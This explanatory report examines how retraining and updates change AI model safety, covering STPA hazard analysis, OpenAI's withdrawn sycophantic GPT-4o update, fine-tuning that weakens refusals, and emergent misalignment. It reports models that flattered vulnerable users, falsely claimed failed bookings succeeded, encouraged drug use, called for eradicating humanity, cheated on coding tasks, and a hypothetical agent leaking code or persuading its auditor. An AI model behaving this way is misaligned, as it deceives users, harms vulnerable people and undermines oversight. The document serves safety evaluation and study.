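An invented example shows how much can go wrong even when the system's diagram stays the same. An image service generates a million images a day, of which 0.1% break its rules, and its output filter misses 2% of those. The company then retrains the generator to follow prompts more closely. The new version produces rule-breaking images three times as often, and because they look different from the ones the filter was trained on, the filter now misses 5% of them.

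| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Images per day | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Disallowed images generated | 1,000 (0.1%) | 3,000 (0.3%) |
| Share that the filter misses | 2% | 5% |
| Disallowed images that reach users | 20 | 150 |
| Miss rate according to the filter's old test | 2% | 2% |

Tripling the number of disallowed images would have let 60 through at the old miss rate, and the higher miss rate would have let 50 through at the old volume. Because their effects multiply, the two changes together let 150 through, 7.5 times as many as before.

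The old test uses stored images from the previous generator. Neither those images nor the filter has changed, so the result is the same as last month. That result is correct only for the previous generator's images, which the service no longer produces.

The product team releases the retrained generator and sets the filter's threshold, the score above which the filter blocks an image. The filter blocks some of the generator's images and lets the rest through to users. The test result goes back to the team, which concludes that the filter still misses 2% and leaves the threshold where it is. This loop has a gap because the test includes none of the new images.

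An STPA entry for this case would record that the product team releases the retrained generator after testing the filter only on the earlier version's images, which leads to unsafe images. In the loss scenario, the team has a wrong process model because its feedback is outdated. The resulting safety requirement is that before releasing a retrained generator, the team must test the filter on a sample of that generator's images.

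That test would close the gap and raise the measured miss rate to 5%, but choosing which images to label takes care. In a random sample of 100,000 new images, about 300 would be disallowed, and the filter would miss about 15 of them. People would have to label all 100,000 to find those 15. Checking only the images the filter let through would be worse, since about one in 6,600 of them is disallowed.

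An easier way is to use prompts that are likely to produce disallowed images. This can give a good estimate of the miss rate, provided the images resemble those that real users would get. It does not show how often real users get disallowed images, so the team needs to measure that too. A team that measured the new 5% miss rate but still assumed that 0.1% of images were disallowed would expect 50 a day to get through, a third of the true number.

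Some of the evidence takes no extra work to collect. The filter would correctly block 2,850 disallowed images a day instead of 980, and that sudden increase should prompt someone to investigate. In the arrangement from the 2023 study, though, the product team does not see the output filter's results, and staff who do see them might take the increase as a sign that the filter is working well.

The old test is still worth running alongside the new one. If the same filter gives a result of 2% on the old images and 5% on the new ones, the change is in the images and not in the filter's software.

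Even with better feedback, the team still has to decide what to do. Lowering the threshold would catch more disallowed images but also block more acceptable ones. If it blocked another 1% of acceptable images, users would lose nearly 10,000 of them a day to stop at most 150 disallowed ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad those 150 are. The team could instead retrain the filter on the new images, or hold back the generator until it has done so. Both are much easier before the release, because each day of delay afterwards lets through 130 more disallowed images than the old version did.

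### STPA for frontier models

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to the most capable models. The companies that build these models publish safety frameworks, which define dangerous capability levels and the precautions the companies will take when a model reaches them. According to Mylius, some of these frameworks mentioned expert workshops and internal discussions, but none described a systematic way of finding hazards.

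Mylius analysed a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak confidential code. The company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, so other models and a human auditor check its work, and staff can shut it down. Mylius concentrated on one of 18 listed hazards, the agent sending confidential data outside the company, and traced four unsafe control actions back to possible causes.

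Several of the causes lie outside the model. Staff might shut the agent down too late because the security team lacks the authority to overrule research managers who want their results. A function that should clear the agent's memory might contain a bug, and nobody checks that the memory is empty. The agent might also persuade the human auditor to approve its work, which could happen only if the two can communicate and the auditor is open to persuasion. Mylius derived these possibilities from the sketch, and no company has reported them as faults.

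Mylius lists evaluation results among the inputs to a controller's process model, and incident reports as evidence that can confirm or contradict the analysis. The system also has a periodic evaluator, which tests the monitors and the human auditor at scheduled times, for example with simulated attacks. These tests keep the feedback up to date, much as testing the image filter on new images does.

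However, a schedule protects against gradual decline better than against sudden change. If the company replaces the agent the day after an evaluation, it relies on the old agent's results until the next evaluation. In the sketch, one monitor is a second copy of the agent, so an update to the model would change both. Another monitor is a weaker model that the company trusts, and it might miss more of what a more capable agent does. Mylius examined only the deployment phase, not updates, but these consequences follow from the diagram.

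Mylius also expects the diagram to save work when a system changes. A team can see which control actions depend on the changed part and revisit those, rather than having to search for them in a written description or rely on what people remember. This seems plausible for new tools or staff roles, but less so for retraining, because nearly everything in the diagram depends on the model.

### Whether the method can predict a bad update

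STPA does not estimate how likely a hazard is. In the image example, STPA would list the same unsafe control action whether 20 or 150 disallowed images got through, so the team could not use the list alone to decide whether to delay the release. In FMEA, by contrast, engineers score each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores.

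The reliability of those scores depends on the feedback behind them. Suppose engineers rate the filter's failure 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 2 for detection because they test for it regularly, giving a product of 48. If they then realise that the test contains no images from the new generator, they might raise the detection score to 9, which would increase the product to 216. The test gave them false confidence, and they would not have discovered this by multiplying the scores.

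Mylius responds to the charge of subjectivity by arguing that data on severe risks from frontier AI are sparse, and that calculations can break down for unprecedented events. That defence is reasonable for catastrophes but much weaker for a service that makes a million images a day and could count its failures. For such a service, hazard analysis and ordinary statistics fit together fairly well, since the analysis can identify what the team has failed to measure and the statistics can show how often it happens.

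The results also depend on who does the analysis. In all three works, one person led it or did it alone, and none compares lists that separate teams produced for the same system. The 2023 study warns that a different choice of scope can give drastically different results, and that none of its researchers had ten years of experience in safety engineering. Rismani and colleagues respond by calling for industry standards for a good PHASE analysis, and recommend an interdisciplinary team. They also warn that a company could use a poor analysis to justify an unsafe design or give outsiders false assurance. A developer under pressure to launch an update would have a motive to do so.

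Another objection, which Rismani and colleagues concede, is that PHASE takes time and expertise. Mylius responds by citing a 2021 Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They reported defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is the best practical evidence in any of the three works, but it concerns the reliability of a service rather than harm from a generative model, and it relies on Google's own judgement of what would have happened. Five months is also a long time for a developer that updates a model every few weeks, although later analyses could reuse most of the diagram.

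None of these works follows a product through an update, which is the central gap. The two medical systems were still in research, the image generator was a composite, and Mylius worked from a sketch of a safety case. In 2023, Rismani and colleagues checked their findings against problems that other researchers and journalists had already reported, which showed that the method can recover known problems. They accept that full validation is difficult because the analysis predicts failures that have not happened yet, and they invite other researchers to test and criticise the method.

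Mylius proposes a pilot in which one or two people at an AI company apply STPA to a single threat, compare their results with the hazards the company already knows about, and record the cost. For updates, the analysts could list the hazards they expect before a release and compare the list afterwards with what went wrong. They would also have to count the predictions that didn't come true, since a long enough list will contain almost any fault. It would help to have another team look for hazards without STPA, using the same information and number of hours. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found the causes in the safety case, and other systematic methods might do as well.

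Analysing an update after it has failed is easier than analysing it beforehand but proves less, because the analyst already knows which part of the loop failed. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 allows only this weaker test.

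## April 2025: The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The company expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it made no advance announcement and gave few details in its release notes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on X that the update had improved GPT-4o's intelligence and personality.

Users complained almost at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some anonymous.

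By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had accepted that the update had a problem. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. Late that night the company changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day, so some users had the update for up to five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation published that week. The company published a much longer one on 2 May.

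Outsiders could inspect only the system prompt, and it misled people about the cause. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the old prompt included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", while the new one included an instruction to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery. An OpenAI employee first blamed the old system message. The company later confirmed that the "vibe" instruction was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The fault was in the retrained weights, and the new prompt only reduced its effects until the rollback. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), system prompts affect a model's output less than post-training does.

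### Why flattery was a safety problem

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. The April update flattered people, but OpenAI also found that it validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

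The danger also depended on how people used the chatbot. OpenAI admitted that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than they had a year earlier, and that the company had not made this use a primary focus.

It is hard to say how much harm this update did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. But the update was live for only a few days, and some of these people had been talking to ChatGPT for weeks or months. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents have sued OpenAI, began discussing suicide with the chatbot in March and died by suicide in April. Such cases are evidence about GPT-4o over several updates, and without a comparison group we can't tell how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

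The rollback made the hazard smaller and much less conspicuous, but the version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI internally called the withdrawn version HH and the restored one, from late March, GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved at mathematics, science and coding. Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates also covered GG. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, which it presumably was compared with HH.

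### How the training went wrong

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

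The invented example of the blunt and the flattering answer shows how changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. The blunt answer scored 0.8 for correctness and 0.4 for user approval, and the flattering one scored 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weighting on correctness, and approval gets the rest, the two answers tie when:

0.8w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.5w + 0.9(1 − w), so w = 0.625

Suppose w starts at 80% and each of three changes lowers it by seven points:

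| Changes included | Weighting on correctness | Blunt answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Any one | 73% | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Any two | 66% | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| All three | 59% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

A team that tested each change separately would see the blunt answer score higher in all three tests. Only the combined changes go past the point where the two answers tie, and training then starts to push the model toward the other answer. The real case was surely more complicated, because memory and fresher data don't act directly on the weightings. OpenAI also did not publish the weightings it used.

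OpenAI called this an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". In its first post, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company examined the ingredients of HH and concluded more firmly that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The three accounts agree, but they all come from OpenAI. Neither post reports retraining the same model without the thumbs signal and comparing the two, which would be a stronger test.

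### What experiments show about training on approval

About five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated a developer that retrains its model on users' ratings. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, talk to simulated users played by other language models, and converted those users' reactions into the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They then trained the model towards the approved responses and away from the disapproved ones, collected new conversations with the retrained model, and repeated the process. The 28 types of situation included therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, political questions and advice about risky behaviour.

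Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with the other 98%. It scored about the same on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but reduced the harm only a little. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking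 conversations, though, the model trained this way stopped lying and began to talk people out of booking.

The study used only simulated users, whom Williams and colleagues deliberately made exploitable. They also trained the model mainly on user approval, whereas OpenAI used it as one signal among several. The study therefore shows what this kind of training can do, but not how strongly it affected GPT-4o. HH's flattery was also far less selective. It was obvious to many people, which is why OpenAI heard about it so quickly. A version that flattered only one user in 50 would probably have stayed in use for much longer.

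Real people have a fairly weak preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between responses. People chose the more validating response more often than the less validating one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, but ties were the most common result in all three.

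The gap varied widely between collections and types of conversation. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they prefer, is probably the collection most like ChatGPT's ratings. Its gap was 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations, 16.3 in high-stakes ones, and 23.4 when the user had made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships. In the collection with the smallest average gap, the figure for such claims was −2.3, so annotators slightly preferred the less validating answer. The gap evidently depends a lot on who gives the ratings and what they think they are being asked.

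Even a weak preference can have a strong effect if training amplifies it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a formal demonstration that optimising a model against a learned reward can enlarge biases in the preference data.

OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. This suggests that memory has a fairly general effect, although the profiles were synthetic and the researchers had written the questions to invite agreement.

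Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They tested three open models with public copies from each training stage. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning, from 81.8% to 93.5% on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came in a stage that follows preference training and rewards verifiably correct answers.

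These small models had 3 to 8 billion weights, and their developers had used fixed data sets instead of live ratings from customers. Yang and colleagues also asked where sycophancy first appears, while OpenAI was explaining why one version was worse than the last. The two accounts are compatible if a model already tends to agree with people after supervised fine-tuning, and later rewards restrain or strengthen that tendency. In that case, removing the thumbs signal would return a model to its earlier level of sycophancy but no lower, which fits what happened with GG.

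### Why the review let it through

The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. Engineers had produced many candidates and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Offline evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it.

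The control loop had no feedback channel for flattery, so the team could release a more flattering model without measuring that trait. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had already developed a test for flattery in 2022.

The problem with the A/B test was instead that the team misinterpreted feedback that was probably accurate. According to four employees, HH was the clear winner because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. But people may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because it flatters them, and the return rate doesn't show which. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings to train the model, so users' approval in the trial partly confirmed that the training had worked, but it was not independent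 evidence that approval was a good thing to train for.

The trial was also poorly suited to detecting harm to a small group of users. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, too few to noticeably change the average ratings.

The expert testers did give a warning, but accounts differ on how specific it was. According to OpenAI, some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to continue conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true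 if those discussions never reached the formal review, which would be another break in the feedback.

The people deciding on the release knew that some testers were uneasy, but they gave more weight to good scores and a favorable A/B test. This was a fault in the controller's decision-making, because the feedback had reached them and the company had no rule for when a warning without a score should stop a launch. OpenAI later described the release as the wrong call.

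Monitoring detected the problem within two days of the release, largely because the flattery was blatant. OpenAI was less prepared to detect serious harm. Its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its May post, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

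Some of this was visible by August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the new default model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with the new model among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The feedback had improved, because the company was now using A/B tests to measure a harm as well as approval.

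However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. A model trained this way may learn to avoid only the flattery that the scoring method recognises. A review on the forum LessWrong, *gpt 5s are alive basic facts benchmarks and the model card*, accepts that subtler flattery is a large short-term improvement but warns that it will be harder to notice. The booking model that stopped lying and began discouraging bookings is a small example of the same problem.

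Other gaps took longer to close. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, introduced tests for emotional reliance and for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. The company had no such tests when it launched the August version of ChatGPT's default model, so it ran them on that version retrospectively:

| Share of responses that followed OpenAI's policy | Version of 15 August | Version of 3 October |
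|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

The August scores look alarming partly because OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. They are weak evidence about ordinary conversations, but they do show how much a release process can miss. In its May post, the company had named mental health and emotional over-reliance as safety concerns, but three months later it launched a model without these tests.

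By November, the new tests were part of the review before each release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI had made more conversational, did slightly worse on both tests than the October version. A/B tests also suggested, with low statistical confidence, that it was worse on emotional reliance. OpenAI disclosed the regressions and launched the model anyway. That may have been reasonable, since hardly any update could pass a rule against all regressions, but the addendum doesn't state how large a regression would have stopped the launch.

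Commercial pressure also continued. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This goal is close to the measure on which HH had done well in April, although the reporting does not show that the goal was decisive in the launch of GPT-5.1.

OpenAI changed the tests again for its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). Its fixed mental health conversations had become too easy to distinguish good models from better ones, so it used simulated users who respond to what the model writes. In the emotional reliance test, the share of messages that broke OpenAI's policy rose from 0.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 3.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI reports that this increase was not statistically significant. Since the increase was sevenfold, the test probably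 had too few independent conversations to show whether it was real. OpenAI saw no such increase in its trials with real users and promised to investigate the difference.

Neither the GPT-5.1 addendum nor the GPT-5.5 Instant card reports a sycophancy score. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally, but outsiders can't tell from these documents whether the behaviour that led to the new tests has returned.

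### The harm in taking GPT-4o away

OpenAI created the opposite hazard when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 was less validating and challenged delusional thinking, and Stanford University psychiatrists who compared the two models found it better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend, much as Replika's users had after its update. OpenAI had intended to retire GPT-4o immediately, but brought it back after users objected. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 (Silberling, 2026, *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*). By then, GPT-4o was central to several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions, and it still scored higher for sycophancy than any other OpenAI model.

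Keeping the update and suddenly withdrawing it both carried risks, which may have fallen largely on the same people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study can't show whether heavy use made people unwell or unwell people used it more, but in both cases the heaviest users were probably the most vulnerable to the flattery and to its sudden removal. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

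Bringing GPT-4o back spared some of these people an abrupt loss but left a highly sycophantic model available for another six months. OpenAI has since tried to offer the warmth separately, by letting customers choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid". This may be difficult to do safely, because training a language model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic (Ibrahim and others, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues).

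## 2023 to 2026: What retraining carries into the next version

A developer who retrains a model to change one trait can't confine the change to that trait, because all of the model's traits depend on the same weights. The next version often starts from the current one's weights or learns from its output, so a side effect can remain in later versions after the developer has dropped the change that caused it.

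### Harmless examples and weaker refusals

Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and later training can undo part of it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat on popular, harmless data sets. After training on several of these, the models complied with harmful requests significantly more often. Safety declined less than it did with deliberately harmful data, but a customer could cause this decline unintentionally.

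Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, give the example of someone who customises a model for a school app without realising that this also removes safeguards. They interpret this as fine-tuning removing a restraint, since the model could already produce harmful answers and had only learned not to. They therefore want developers to warn customers that fine-tuning may remove the original safeguards.

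The size of the loss varies enormously. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned four small open models on ordinary data from up to five fields, making one pass through each data set. They measured how often each model refused harmful requests, averaged over seven benchmarks:

| Model | Refusal rate before | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
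|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

The last five columns give the change in percentage points. Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less than before. After training on code, one Llama model's refusal rate fell by 64.5 points while Qwen's barely fell, so a developer can't predict the drop from the subject of the data. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smallest changes are hard to interpret, but chance is unlikely to explain falls of 30 or 40 points.

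Results also differ between benchmarks. After medical fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the requests in one benchmark and 22.1% in another, so a team that used only the first might have seen little wrong.

General benchmarks can miss the harm that matters most for a particular product. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that invited unlawful discrimination in lending, the original model already used traits such as sex or religion as a justification in 66.7% of its answers, and the fine-tuned model did so in 95.8%. The refusal rate on those prompts fell from 8.3% to zero. These lending percentages are consistent with a test of 24 prompts, which would mean the model went from two refusals to none.

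Fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built on. It found that three medical families (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) had become less safe, while UltraMedical had consistently become safer. The researchers conclude that developers can preserve safety during medical fine-tuning but have to design for it.

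### Repairing a fine-tuned model

Developers can try to protect refusals during fine-tuning or restore them afterwards. Seth and colleagues' software library, SafeTune, collects methods of both kinds. The quickest ones take the difference in weights between a safety-trained model and a reference model, then add some of it to the fine-tuned model.

In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on medical exam questions barely changed. The best patch took 4.3 seconds and raised the refusal rate to 72.0%, recovering about half of the loss, without reducing the exam score. With a different patch at full strength, the model refused only 13.5% of harmful requests and answered 20.7% of the exam questions correctly.

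Some repairs appear to overcorrect. The Llama model that had lost 64.5 points after training on code refused only 13.6% of harmful requests. A slower repair involving further training raised this to 99.1%, far above the original 78.1%. This average covers only requests that a model ought to refuse, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Seth and colleagues therefore measure refusals of harmless requests separately and warn against treating a high average as proof of safety. Another repair they tested reduced a model's score on mathematics problems to zero.

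A repaired model is a new version, so its developer has to test it for regressions, as with any other version. The researchers did not test whether the repairs survive another round of fine-tuning, which matters for a product that keeps changing.

### Narrow training that changes conduct elsewhere

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

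The harm also depended on how the code was presented. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same code presented as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). One explanation is that training on bad work shifts the model towards imitating the kind of author who would produce it. A person who knowingly supplies unsafe code without a warning might also give bad advice on other subjects, but a teacher who supplies it for a lesson probably wouldn't.

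The persona study supports this explanation. It identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that four unrelated subjects shared before any fine-tuning. Suppressing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Removing it from the weight updates instead made almost no difference. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unsettled because researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data.

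The effect is often rare in open models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study in which Dickson trained nine open models on insecure code. Misaligned answers rose from 0.07% to 0.68%, and the rate doubled when the researcher asked for answers in a structured data format. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage also varies by question. The model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted which answers would get worse, which might eventually help developers choose what to test.

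Domingues and colleagues made a much broader comparison, fine-tuning eight open models on each of 13 data sets known to cause the effect. They tested eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content, with about 400 test items for each. They excluded items on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained to give bad medical advice would be expected to give more of it. For each behaviour, they calculated:

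shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The shift is the increase in misbehavior after fine-tuning, divided by the largest increase possible. If a model misbehaved on 20% of prompts before and 60% after, the shift would be 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Part of Ministral's figure may reflect lost ability, since its scores on ordinary tests also fell by 6.7 points. The training method may have changed too little of Qwen3.8's unusual design to affect its behavior, so its result isn't good evidence that newer models are immune.

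Many studies of emergent misalignment use only eight questions and report one overall rate. That rate tracked the average shift fairly well, but it often didn't show which behaviours had changed. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical overall rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. As with negative flips, the kinds of errors can change while the summary figure stays the same.

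When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on the same prompts with good answers, the shifts were close to zero. This seems to conflict with Seth and colleagues' results, because several of the eight behaviours involve answering harmful requests. However, the studies used different models, data and training settings, and the good answers may have reinforced safe behaviour in a way that ordinary code exercises don't. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once and used language models to judge the answers.

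Developers may accidentally cause a problem similar to the one caused by training on bad advice. Kaplan describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning, then became misaligned on six other evaluations. Further safety training on chat prompts made its chat answers look aligned, but the model was still misaligned when it carried out tasks as an agent.

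### How much drift a test can detect

A developer would need about 4,000 independent answers from each version to reliably detect a rise in misalignment from 0.4% to 0.9% by the usual statistical thresholds. Asking the same eight questions many times doesn't provide that many, because repeated answers to the same question aren't independent.

Kaplan built a test whose results include an estimate of their precision. Its two main parts each contain 30 questions, and each question is worded six ways. One part checks whether a model declines opportunities to gain more resources, access or influence than its task needs, and the other checks whether it accepts being stopped or modified. A third part contains 35 clearly harmful requests, which a model should refuse.

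Kaplan first tested each model twice without changing it. On the self-interest questions, the two results typically differed by about three percentage points. The smallest fall these questions could reliably detect was about three points for a model that nearly always gave the aligned answer, and between 6.5 and 11 points for models with more variable answers. For the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable fall was between 11 and 23 points.

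Kaplan then fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions. The proportion of subtly harmful answers varied, but the questions and the amount of training stayed the same. The comparison was with a model trained only on correct answers, which separated the effect of the harmful advice from that of fine-tuning itself. The table shows how far the share of aligned answers to the self-interest questions fell, in percentage points:

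| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | – | – | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |

Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers. After training on data in which 75% of the answers were harmful, the model seemed unaffected as long as it reasoned first. With reasoning turned off, its share of aligned answers was 30 points lower, and it gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% when it reasoned first.

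Even brief reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run at the 75% level, the fall was about 21 points with no reasoning and five after 256 tokens (words or word fragments), although the model had usually not finished reasoning by then. Kaplan suggests that reasoning may allow the original safety training to take effect again, or that the new training mainly affected direct answers because its examples contained no reasoning. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

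This matters for updates because developers and customers often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. A developer could retrain a model, test it with reasoning on and find no problem. Months later, another team could turn reasoning off to make the service cheaper and expose the effect of the earlier retraining. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and off.

The models trained only on correct medical advice did not become more self-interested, but they refused fewer harmful requests. Llama's refusal rate fell by 19 points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with reasoning off. The Llama result is close to the smallest change the test could reliably detect, and Kaplan had not planned either comparison in advance. Still, both results are consistent with what Qi and colleagues found.

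Readings of a model's internal activity are more sensitive but harder to interpret. On Qwen, the reading associated with power-seeking rose steadily with the share of harmful advice in the training data. However, training on correct advice alone had already moved the reading without making the model's behavior less aligned, and this shift was about twice as large as the further shift from harmful advice. A developer who relied on the reading without comparing it with that of a model trained only on correct advice would have raised a false alarm.

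Kaplan tested two small models and two subjects, mostly with one training run at each level, and included no updates by commercial developers. The method is more useful than the exact figures, because a team could apply it to its own update by training once with the questionable data and once without. The method could not detect a model that deliberately behaved well in tests.

### How the goblins spread

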